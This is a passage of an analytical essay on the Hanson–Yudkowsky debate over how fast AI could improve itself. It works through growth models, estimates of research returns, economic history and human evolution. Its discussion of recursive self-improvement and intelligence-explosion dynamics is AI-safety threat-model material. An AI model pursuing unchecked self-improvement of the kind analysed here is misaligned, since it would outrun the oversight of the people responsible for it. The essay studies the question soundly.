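| 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 1.16 | 53% |

Small improvements greatly outnumber large ones in every row, but in the last row the few large ones account for more than half of the gain. Researchers therefore can't tell which of the two men is right by counting improvements. They would have to measure how much each one contributed.

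Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of large, lumpy innovations that had made a big difference to a system's performance could change his mind. Important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would also influence him.

As a researcher, he had noticed that papers often presented a diagram of a system's architecture, but that good systems were good mostly because people had worked hard to make the whole system function. He proposed building systems with different architectures, varying the effort put into each, and measuring how much each factor matters. If a better architecture improves results by 10%, it deserves attention but won't put anyone far ahead. If it improves them by a factor of 10 or 100, a team that has one could suddenly be that far ahead of everyone else. This is a better test than the page of insights because researchers can change the architecture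 while holding the effort fixed.

### One learning method for many tasks

Neural networks have made the module theory harder to defend in its original form. A single training method, applied to one large network and an enormous amount of text, produces a system that can translate, write programs and answer questions about law, without programmers writing a separate module for each task. If general ability required people to improve thousands of parts one by one, a single method shouldn't have raised performance on so many tasks at once.

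Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) responds to the psychologist's argument that any intelligent system is good at solving some problems but not others. Alexander argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. Hanson could accept this, because he defines intelligence as an average over tasks, though it is harder to explain with his theory why performance improved on so many tasks at once. But the later model also used far more computing power and data, and Hanson had said that computing power and knowledge would matter more than architecture.

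Hanson responded to the new systems in *Foom Update*, written when they had produced noteworthy demonstrations but little commercial use. He granted that relatively simple architectures and basic algorithms, with enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets, had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. He also granted that architecture seemed to have a substantial influence on performance, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI systems. This partly shifts from his emphasis in 2014, but the size of the influence is unclear, since "substantial" could mean a 30% gain or a tripling.

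He still thought a local explosion was unlikely. The new systems had done "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement, and the best were not much better than the second and third best.

The observation about self-improvement is now out of date. Smith cites a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though the report relies partly on non-public data. That acceleration could come from many small gains, so it doesn't contradict Hanson's view of step sizes. But the narrow lead of the best systems doesn't support his view, because the lead would also stay narrow if one laboratory made a very large improvement and the others soon copied it.

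Hanson's best answer to the objection from general learning methods is an analogy he gave AI Impacts in 2019. Most programs spend most of their time in a few lines of code. In a program of 100,000 lines, 100 might account for 90% of the running time. A brain runs its parts in parallel, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. Someone who worked out the simple algorithm there might seem to understand almost the whole brain, while knowing hardly anything about the equivalent of the other 99,900 lines, which seldom run but are essential. Similarly, a simple learning method could account for most of a neural network's computation and still leave out much of what intelligence requires.

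This is a good reason not to mistake impressive performance for complete understanding, but a weaker argument for slow accumulation, because people can improve something without understanding it in detail. An optimising compiler can speed up thousands of lines of code that its user has never read. Training likewise adjusts all of a network's connections, including those that matter only occasionally. The connections may well form something like Hanson's specialised modules, but a better learning rule could still improve them all at once.

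Hanson's emphasis on knowledge has held up better. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many of the small insights he had in mind. In *Beware Othering AIs* (September 2026), he called cultural evolution humanity's "superpower" and wrote that people are giving AIs their culture, as they do with children. The post is about whether people can trust AIs, not the size of improvements, but it is consistent with his view that ability comes largely from accumulated knowledge.

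People took thousands of years to accumulate their knowledge, whereas a model can absorb much of it in months of training. So even if ability consists mostly of small insights, a new system doesn't have to acquire them slowly. But to go beyond what people know, it has to find new insights, and the rising difficulty of finding them can slow it down too.

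## The case that small gains are enough if they come fast

John Clark, another contributor to the Extropians list, accepted that AI progress might depend on many small insights, but he didn't see why that should keep it slow. In a passage that Hanson quoted on 11 September 1998, Clark supposed that AI needs a billion small insights and asked what happens "if their rate of discovery increases astronomically". A billion insights would take 2.7 million years at one a day, but less than twelve days at a thousand a second.

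If Clark was correct, Hanson could be right about step sizes and still be wrong about how suddenly AI would overtake people. Hanson replied that he had been answering Yudkowsky, whose analysis depended on a few big wins. He said he would need to hear why the rate of discovery should rise so much.

One reason Clark had offered was that an AI could write what it learned straight into its own design. Genes don't record what an animal learns during its life, but culture passes on what people learn, and an AI's whole development would work like culture. Hanson agreed that this would make an AI develop faster, all else being equal. They disagreed about how much faster, and about whether all else was equal.

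### Hanson's equations

Two weeks later, Hanson tried to put Yudkowsky's argument into equations. He wrote P for computing power, O for how well optimised the AI's code is, and I for its intelligence. A prime marks the rate at which a quantity grows, and each rate depends on the present level of all three:

- An AI that works only on its hardware gets P′ = A(P, O, I).
- An AI that works only on its code gets O′ = B(P, O, I).
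- An AI that works only on its intelligence gets I′ = C(P, O, I).

An AI that divides its time between tasks progresses on each in proportion to the time it spends, so one that spends half its time on its code improves it at half the rate B.

The outcome depends on the shapes of A, B and C, which nobody knew. In a message Yudkowsky quoted, Hanson used C as his example. Growth is slower than exponential if C is concave, meaning each extra unit of intelligence adds less to the rate of improvement than the last, and faster if C is convex, meaning each unit adds more. Many functions are neither, and one that bends upwards for a while and then flattens would give a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had listed a breakthrough as one logical possibility without arguing that it was likely.

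Hanson's own reason to doubt that C is strongly convex was that an AI tries its best ideas first. He asked "why should AI abilities get better faster than the problems get harder?" and said that this hadn't happened in similar cases, such as computer hardware.

Yudkowsky thought that architectural changes mattered more than optimisation, but Hanson answered that a programmer's ideas for new architectures form a list of possible improvements too. Yudkowsky said that a smarter AI could write a new list, and Hanson asked for an argument that AI would differ from other growing systems that renew their lists.

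Hanson's own example of computer hardware provides an argument that small gains are enough if they come fast. Forethought cites estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures may be somewhat too high, but they suggest that chips improved much faster than the problems got harder. The engineers didn't speed up as chips improved, but an AI that does its own research would, like the researchers in Yudkowsky's chip example who run on the computers they improve.

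### Fifty gains of 10%

Hanson's list gives definite answers with just one more number. Suppose each success makes the system 10% faster, the first success takes a month, and each success needs g times as many trials as the one before. The second success takes g ÷ 1.10 months, because it needs g times as many trials but the system runs them 10% faster. Each later success also takes g ÷ 1.10 times as long as the one before.

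| g | Wait for the 10th success | Wait for the 50th success | Total time for 50 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 20 days | 3 days | 20 months |
| 1.10 | 1 month | 1 month | 50 months |
| 1.20 | 2.2 months | 71 months | 70 years |

The fifty gains are the same in every row, and together they make the system about 117 times as fast. The middle row is the exact balance described earlier, with one success a month indefinitely. With g at 1.05, the waits shrink so quickly that they never total more than 22 months, however many successes follow. The model therefore implies infinitely many successes by the end of the 22nd month. This isn't a forecast, because real trials take some minimum time and software can't become infinitely efficient.

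A system can make up for smaller gains by finding them faster. If each success brings only 1%, the system needs about 480 successes for the same total, and the dividing line moves from 1.10 to 1.01. The whole run still takes about as long as before if each success takes about a tenth as long to find and the difficulty rises correspondingly slowly. This supports Clark, because many tiny gains can add up to as much as a few large ones. But the result also depends on how quickly the next insight gets harder to find, which Clark left out.

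The dividing line at a g of 1.10 is the same as the one at an r of 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling the system's speed takes just over seven successes at 10% each. With g at 1.05, each doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last. With g at 1.10 it needs twice as much, and with g at 1.20 it needs 3.8 times as much. Over a long run, r equals ln 1.10 ÷ ln g, so these three values of g correspond to an r of about 2, exactly 1 and about 0.5. Any g below 1.10 gives an r above 1.

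Forethought reaches the same threshold by counting research papers. In its example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the waits keep growing, from 2 months to 3 to 4.5. With 1.5 times as many, they shrink from 2 months to 1.5 to 1.1, and even an endless series of doublings takes eight months in total. Ordinary improvements that feed back into research are enough for this argument, without a sudden jump in ability.

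### A burst without a runaway

An r below 1 means progress slows down, but it can start very fast. If the system in the last row of the table ran a hundred times as fast from the beginning, it would make its first fifty gains in about eight months instead of seventy years. The next fifty would take about 54 years. The first eight months would look very much like an explosion, even though each gain took longer than the one before.

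Forethought gives a reason to expect a large initial boost, the kind of analysis Hanson had asked Clark for. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025, the computers that trained such a system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, each producing about ten words a second. Forethought expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. Once AI could do all the work of AI research, those copies could replace a much smaller number of people.

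The boost may be smaller than the number of copies suggests. The first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Forethought roughly guesses that the doubling time for software efficiency might fall from about six months to a month or two.

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, and then much more slowly. Forethought very roughly compares this thirtyfold gain with the yearly progress of leading AI systems at the time, which included gains from better and more numerous chips. If r were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before, and the fifth would take about five days.

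Progress can also speed up because more people and machines join in. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that research can accelerate in calendar time even as each comparable advance takes more and more work. He uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when each system can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor. On fixed hardware, this is the same as the earlier condition on g. A system that gets 10% more from its chips uses less computation for its next success only if the number of trials it needs rises by less than 10%.

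Sunehag's distinction makes recent speed hard to interpret. He cites GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which reported 7.38 billion saved code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of this activity may come from AI getting better at improving AI. But activity would also rise if companies ran many more copies of the same system, even if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

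### What the estimates of r show

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this for the research group Epoch in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Forethought reports Epoch's central estimates for five kinds of software. The last column below gives the g that would produce each estimate if every success brought 10%.

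| Software | Central estimate of r | Equivalent g |
|---|---|---|
| Logic solvers (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.03 |
| Learning by trial and error (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.07 |
| Linear programming, used to allocate resources | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.13 |

Four of the five are above 1. The exception is chess, which Yudkowsky had used to show how much room for improvement experts can leave in software. The two findings are compatible, because large gains may remain in a program even if each one takes more effort to find than the last.

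The ranges are wide. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't exclude a value below 1. Epoch also measured effort by the number of researchers, so the estimate is inaccurate if the average researcher's productivity changed over the period. The estimate is also about how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can support depends on how efficiently a system runs.

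Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, adjusted these figures for a future AI research system. They first raised them because improvements in training combine with improvements in scaffolds and running speed, and because software also gives AI new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Each of these might double r, which gave them a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers had ever more computing power.

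The adjustments are informed judgements, not measurements, and the final range covers almost exactly the span between the top and bottom rows of the table of fifty gains, so the gains could take anywhere from twenty months to seventy years. Eth and Davidson thought a self-sustaining acceleration was at least decently likely, but the historical data alone isn't enough to choose between the two ends of the range.

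The value of r would not stay the same either. A fixed amount of hardware must have some physical limit to what it can do, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Forethought sees no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the feedback loop between AI and AI research is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. Their condition for this is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

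The first number is the return to research, which corresponds roughly to r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, and they give no range. The third number is how much AI ability rises as software becomes more efficient. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score.

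The second number is how much each point on that index raises research productivity, and there is almost no direct evidence about it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to be strong enough, and got 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from the older model to the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

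They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

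This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If that return were 2, the top of Forethought's range, the required figure would fall to about 8% a point, and 9% would be just enough. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year, which would put the return at about 2 if research inputs only tripled.

On the other hand, they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points is about 4% per point, which is too little even if the return to research is 2. The evidence therefore leans towards their conclusion, but a modest error in the inputs could change that.

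A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, the product of the three numbers is nearly 0.6. If it stayed constant, progress in the model would eventually be more than twice as fast as growth in staff and computing power alone would make it. Progress would slow down again if staff and computing power stopped growing.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides the loop differently, into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stop helping, because the rest of the research has to wait for the tasks that AI can't do. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI could make research only ten times as fast. Yet efficiency is the more likely weak point in this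 analysis, because its returns were lower than capability's in 80% of draws.

### Delays and losses in the loop

Many small improvements never reach the next AI system. They fail their tests, don't combine well with other changes, or wait for someone to review them. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes these losses in his version of the threshold:

R = gain × share that survives ÷ hardening

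The gain is how much a more able AI could raise research productivity. The share that survives is the part of that gain left after testing, training and deployment. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. As with k in Fermi's reactor, the effect of a small improvement grows over later generations of AI if R is above 1 and dies away if R is below 1. If the gain is 3 and the hardening is 2, an organisation that keeps half of the gain has an R of 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, while one that keeps 90% has an R of 1.35. Better testing could therefore raise R above 1 without any new insight into AI.

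In this model, more researchers or more chips speed up progress but don't change R, because they bring forward both the improvements and the harder problems. So fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1, and a system that has just crossed that threshold may look no different from one that hasn't.

The delay between finding an improvement and using it in the next system sets a separate limit on growth. If improvements have to wait for the next training run, an initial advantage can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle, however fast the research goes. If the cycle takes six months and R is 2, the advantage doubles every six months at best. If R is 1.1, doubling takes more than three and a half years.

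Forethought replies that training runs could get shorter. If software made training thirty times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to twenty days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more able system. Changing the scaffold or adding a short round of training would also avoid much of the wait. Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it. But using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training would leave less for making the next system more able.

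Burtsev also finds that a run of self-amplifying gains should end. As researchers near the limit of a given approach, hardening rises until R drops below 1. A new architecture or training method can move the limit and start another run. This supports part of what Hanson and Yudkowsky each argued in 1998. Each list of ideas runs out, and a new list can restart rapid growth, but the model doesn't guarantee that the new list will arrive in time.

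Burtsev compares several invented scenarios. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach a level that stands for human ability and another 72 to reach one that stands for superintelligence. When R rises only slightly above 1 for a while, the two periods shrink to about 13 and 12 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, they are 4.5 years and less than six months. He chose the strength of the feedback and the hardening to show different kinds of behaviour, not to forecast dates. In these scenarios, weak feedback can save decades without producing anything that looks like a sudden takeoff.

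### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need chips to run experiments that test their ideas. In the example of fifty gains, each success made the whole research process 10% faster, including the experiments. Suppose instead that each success speeds up only the thinking, and that the experiments, which take nearly all of the time, run no faster. With g at 1.05, each success takes 5% longer than the last. The fiftieth takes eleven months instead of three days, and all fifty take about seventeen years instead of twenty months.

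Epoch calculated r from historical gains that researchers made while their computing power grew every year. If the extra experiments this allowed were responsible for much of the progress, r would be lower on a fixed set of chips. The growth in hardware may also have given researchers new easy ideas at each scale, since nobody had tried to design algorithms for computers of that size before.

The most direct of Forethought's several replies is that better software lets researchers run experiments with less compute. If training a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took only a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. In the example, if each success also cut the compute needed for experiments by 10%, the waits would shrink again as they did in the original series.

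AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems could put plenty of thought into choosing the most informative experiments, checking each one for mistakes before starting it, and stopping it as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving scaffolds and instructions.

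These replies are persuasive for a fixed kind of experiment, but weaker if researchers always need to test ideas at close to the largest scale their chips allow. Suppose a convincing test takes 1% of a company's chips for a week. The company can then run a hundred tests a week. Better software would let each test achieve more, but the company still couldn't run more than a hundred. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is unclear whether experiments need more computing power as the final training runs grow.

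The available evidence suggests that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements therefore seem to help only on very large computers. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until someone built more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason not to extrapolate from this finding. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had a strong incentive to look for methods that work at large scale. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have a reason to look for methods that work at small scale, as university laboratories with few chips already do, though nobody knows how many such methods there are.

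The number of chips need not stay fixed either. The world's total AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in money to buy more chips. This would allow further experiments, but only as fast as companies can build chip factories and data centres, so it wouldn't produce the kind of acceleration that Clark imagined.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace experiments with more thinking, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If twice the researchers would achieve almost nothing without more computing power, then even a huge number of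 fast AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

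## What evolution and economic growth show

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 1998, nobody had a self-improving AI to measure. Hanson drew much of his evidence from the growth of the world economy, and the two disagreed about how to interpret the evolution of human intelligence. These are the longest available records of growing ability, but neither includes a mind that redesigned its own architecture.

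### Growth rates and levels

Hanson had already studied long-run growth when he asked about easy, large improvements. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which he sent to the mailing list in June, Hanson (1998) wrote that the world economy seemed to have passed through a series of exponential growth modes, periods in which output doubles at a regular interval, such as every thousand years. He set out the evidence in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000).

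No statistics on world output exist for most of history, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated output from population. Until recently, people lived close to subsistence, so higher output mostly meant a larger population. Hanson fitted three growth modes to 54 such estimates, which reach back to 2 million BC.

Hanson combined the output x of an old growth mode with the output y of a new one using the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). If a is large, total output follows whichever mode is larger, so growth speeds up abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old one, while if a is close to zero, the change is slow. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the much more gradual change from farming to industry. Hanson explained the difference by saying that hunters and farmers competed for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

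| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times |

The first row gives the growth of the largest animal brains, not of output, so only the last two ratios compare like with like.

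Hanson concluded that history contains sharp changes in growth rates but not in the levels of output or population. Farming made the economy grow far faster, but output didn't multiply a hundredfold in a few years, and nor did the number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Ice Age Europe. He accepted that growth might speed up again, but thought this was far from supporting predictions that AI would become godlike within weeks.

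The distinction matters less when the new growth rate is very high. Farming and industry together have dominated for about 7,000 years, which is 3% of the time the hunting economy needed to double once. On that timescale, all of civilisation looks like a jump in level. If the next mode sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At two weeks per doubling, it would grow a thousandfold in under five months. Hanson's extrapolation is therefore almost as abrupt as Yudkowsky's forecast, but it has the whole economy speeding up, not just one project.

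The extrapolation depends on very few past transitions, and it changes with the formula. When Hanson added four exponential modes together, the fit was nearly as good, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but the next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. His preferred formula also implied that by 2020 the world economy would be doubling every twelve or thirteen years, or growing almost 6% a year. It has grown by roughly 3 to 4% a year this century.

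It is also uncertain how sharp the past changes were. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could have produced the same history, since more people have more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people, who have still more ideas. But AI Impacts found two occasions when world output doubled more than four times as fast as it ever had before, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. This is evidence of sudden changes, though estimates for such early dates depend on rough guesses about population.

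### More research for the same progress

Growth can stay steady while the research effort needed to sustain it rises. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one contributes. Its main example is computer chips, where the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or grown around 35% a year. But each doubling now required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was adding less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a decline of about 6.8% a year.

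"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, cancer and heart disease. In the United States as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

This supports Hanson's view that improvements get harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the comparison sets a very high standard. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it isn't surprising that doubling the density again took more people. Harder research doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. According to The Roots of Progress, research productivity has been falling for as long as anyone can tell, even when economic growth was at its highest.

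The figures also give a rough equivalent of r. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 6.8%, so r is about 5, close to the hardware estimates that Forethought cites. For the whole American economy, research effort grew by 4.3% a year and productivity by perhaps 1 to 2%, so r is between about a quarter and a half. In the simplest model, chip design would speed up if chips could do the research, but the economy as a whole would not.

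The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore supports opposite conclusions about acceleration. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in 2013. He listed growth curves from chess programs, brains, chips and economies, saw no single law of returns behind them, and argued that researchers should look for the causes of each curve before choosing one as a model for AI.

### Jumps in single technologies

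Steady growth in world output can hide leaps in single technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked for such leaps in 37 trends, including the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It called a jump large if the jump brought more progress than another century on the previous trend would have, and robust if that trend was clear enough to support the comparison.

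Ten events met both conditions. Another five clearly brought between ten and a hundred years of progress at once, and 48 more departed from trends that were too unclear for a firm judgement. One of the ten was the arrival of nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, while the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for their weight.

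These numbers probably overstate how common large jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the cases came from a list of potentially discontinuous technologies, not a random sample. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Still, large gains are common enough that Hanson's observation about the whole economy can't rule them out in a single system.

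Few of these gains were easy. The project that built the first nuclear weapons cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The first working telegraph cable across the Atlantic failed after about a month in 1858, and the second came eight years later.

A jump can also consist of many small improvements that all take effect at once. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one of them could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. An AI could improve in small steps and then suddenly become able to finish a task it had always failed. Its users would see a jump even though its designers had made no large discovery.

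What happened after each jump is most relevant to Hanson's question. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt raised the record height from about 13 metres to 62.5 metres, and Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and by many measures no one built a larger one for forty years. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, improved several times in quick succession. A new kind discovered in 1986 worked at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, a related material worked above 90 degrees the following year, and by 1988 the record was about 125. Large gains sometimes come in a series, but the survey gives little reason to expect a very long one.

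### The rise of modern humans

In 1998, Yudkowsky's main biological example of a big win was the rise of the Cro-Magnons, which he considered a very sharp event. He accepted that people had since improved through many small steps, but told Hanson that this period was misleading because it began just after the breakthrough. He said there had likewise been no big social changes since agriculture and cities, and no big wins in computing since the transistor.

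This is a fair warning about where to start measuring, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because any period of gradual progress could be the interval between two breakthroughs. Hanson, for his part, thought that breakthroughs in human evolution were "short" only compared with a million years.

Later discoveries count against a sudden breakthrough. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that early members of our species, with brains about as large as ours, lived roughly 300,000 years ago. The rounded shape of the modern braincase developed gradually after that. People in southern Africa were engraving pieces of ochre more than 70,000 years ago, long before the Cro-Magnons reached Europe. Most of this evidence suggests that modern behaviour accumulated slowly and unevenly across Africa. Researchers still disagree about how much of it came from genetic changes, larger populations or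 a changing climate.

By 2013 Yudkowsky relied more on the growth of brains over millions of years in hominids (here, humans and their extinct relatives). He inferred from the timing of improvements that they had not become steeply harder. He put the time from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early hominid, to *Homo erectus* at about 3.2 million years, and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans at 1.8 million. He admitted that these species are arbitrary markers, but thought that brain sizes, tools and signs of language also suggested steady or slightly accelerating progress.

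Yudkowsky supported this with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth very little, evolution would keep the energy saving and the brain would shrink. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He inferred that better brain design had made a large brain more worthwhile.

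This is reasonable evidence against steeply falling returns, but it doesn't measure them. Selection for intelligence may have become much stronger as hominids competed more by outwitting each other. If so, each improvement took more selection pressure, and the pace could have stayed steady even as improvements became harder to find. Yudkowsky replied that a mutation needs a noticeable advantage to spread. One that raises an animal's reproductive success by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the species.

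His reply sets a minimum only for a mutation's reproductive advantage, and a tiny gain in intelligence could bring a large advantage if, for example, everyone preferred the slightly smarter mate. Yudkowsky acknowledged this exception but thought it left little room for diminishing returns. He also noted that the evidence is biased, because on planets where intelligence was too hard to evolve, nobody exists to study its history.

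Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that, from his reading of the research, several modest improvements to the brain had made language and cultural evolution possible, without a clear difference in architecture. Yudkowsky described the anatomy similarly, writing that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with a larger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of small adjustments. We can't tell from fossils how important those adjustments were, because a skull preserves the size and outline of a brain but not its wiring.

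Even on Hanson's account, a few modest changes had enormous consequences, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a big win. But a species may gain the ability to accumulate culture only once. Present language models already have it, so an AI built on one is unlikely to gain it again by redesigning itself.

### The size of evolution's steps

Yudkowsky also cited a new theory by the evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr, quoting a summary from the University of Rochester, where Orr worked. The standard theory, which R. A. Fisher proposed in 1930, was that species adapt only through many tiny mutations. Orr compared Fisher's reasoning to tinkering with the inside of a television, where a minor adjustment might improve the picture but rewiring everything almost certainly won't.

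Few individuals carry a new mutation at first, so even a helpful one usually disappears by chance, and the smaller its benefit, the more likely this is. Large mutations are more likely than small ones to do harm, but those that help are more likely to survive.

Orr used mathematics and computer simulations to work out the sizes of the mutations that eventually spread. He found a roughly exponential distribution, with a few large mutations, more medium ones and many small ones. Further simulations in *Evolutionary genetics of adaptation* showed that the pattern generally holds when a species adapts towards a fixed optimum, meaning a best possible form that doesn't change.

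If step sizes follow an exponential distribution, the largest tenth of the steps supply about a third of the total change, the largest fifth supply about half, and the smallest half supply only 15%. If a species adapts in twenty such steps, the largest accounts for about 18% of the change on average. Large steps therefore matter as well as tiny ones, but a single large step typically supplies only a minority of the change.

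The order of the steps fits Hanson's view better. A species far from its optimum can benefit from a large change, but the same change would make a species near its optimum overshoot. Large steps therefore tend to come early, much as Hanson expected researchers to use up their best ideas first. Yudkowsky's long run of large gains would require each breakthrough to move the optimum further away, making new large steps possible, and Orr's model doesn't include such shifts.

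Yudkowsky also overstated the theory's support for punctuated equilibrium, the idea that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. He presented Orr's result as a striking coincidence with his own statements on the subject. But Orr was describing the size of genetic changes, not their timing. A species could change quickly by geological standards through thousands of tiny mutations. In 1998 the theory had not been tested on real species, and Orr was still planning the laboratory work.

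### When the past is a fair guide

Hanson projected past growth into the future, while Yudkowsky used evolution to judge how hard intelligence is to improve. Yudkowsky then asked how fast a mind would improve if it did the work itself.

Yudkowsky's method assumes that what was hard for evolution is also hard for a designer, which is doubtful, as he recognised. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, though people find wheels easy to make. If one mutation is useful only in combination with another, the other has to become common first. By his calculation, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can write hundreds of parts that depend on one another in a day. But evolution can improve a brain without understanding it, whereas an AI redesigning its own architecture may need to understand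 it.

Hanson's method assumes that the causes of past growth will keep working in much the same way. In *AI big wins*, Hanson (1998) argued that positive feedback was not new and that people had long been redesigning AI architectures, so neither obviously suggested a break with history. He was right that feedback alone doesn't imply an explosion, but the strength of the feedback can change, and then an old growth rate may no longer apply.

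Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. For years, unemployment in the United States tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But when the central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky applied the critique to his chip example, asking whether anyone would still expect a doubling to take 18 months if the engineers thought a million times as fast.

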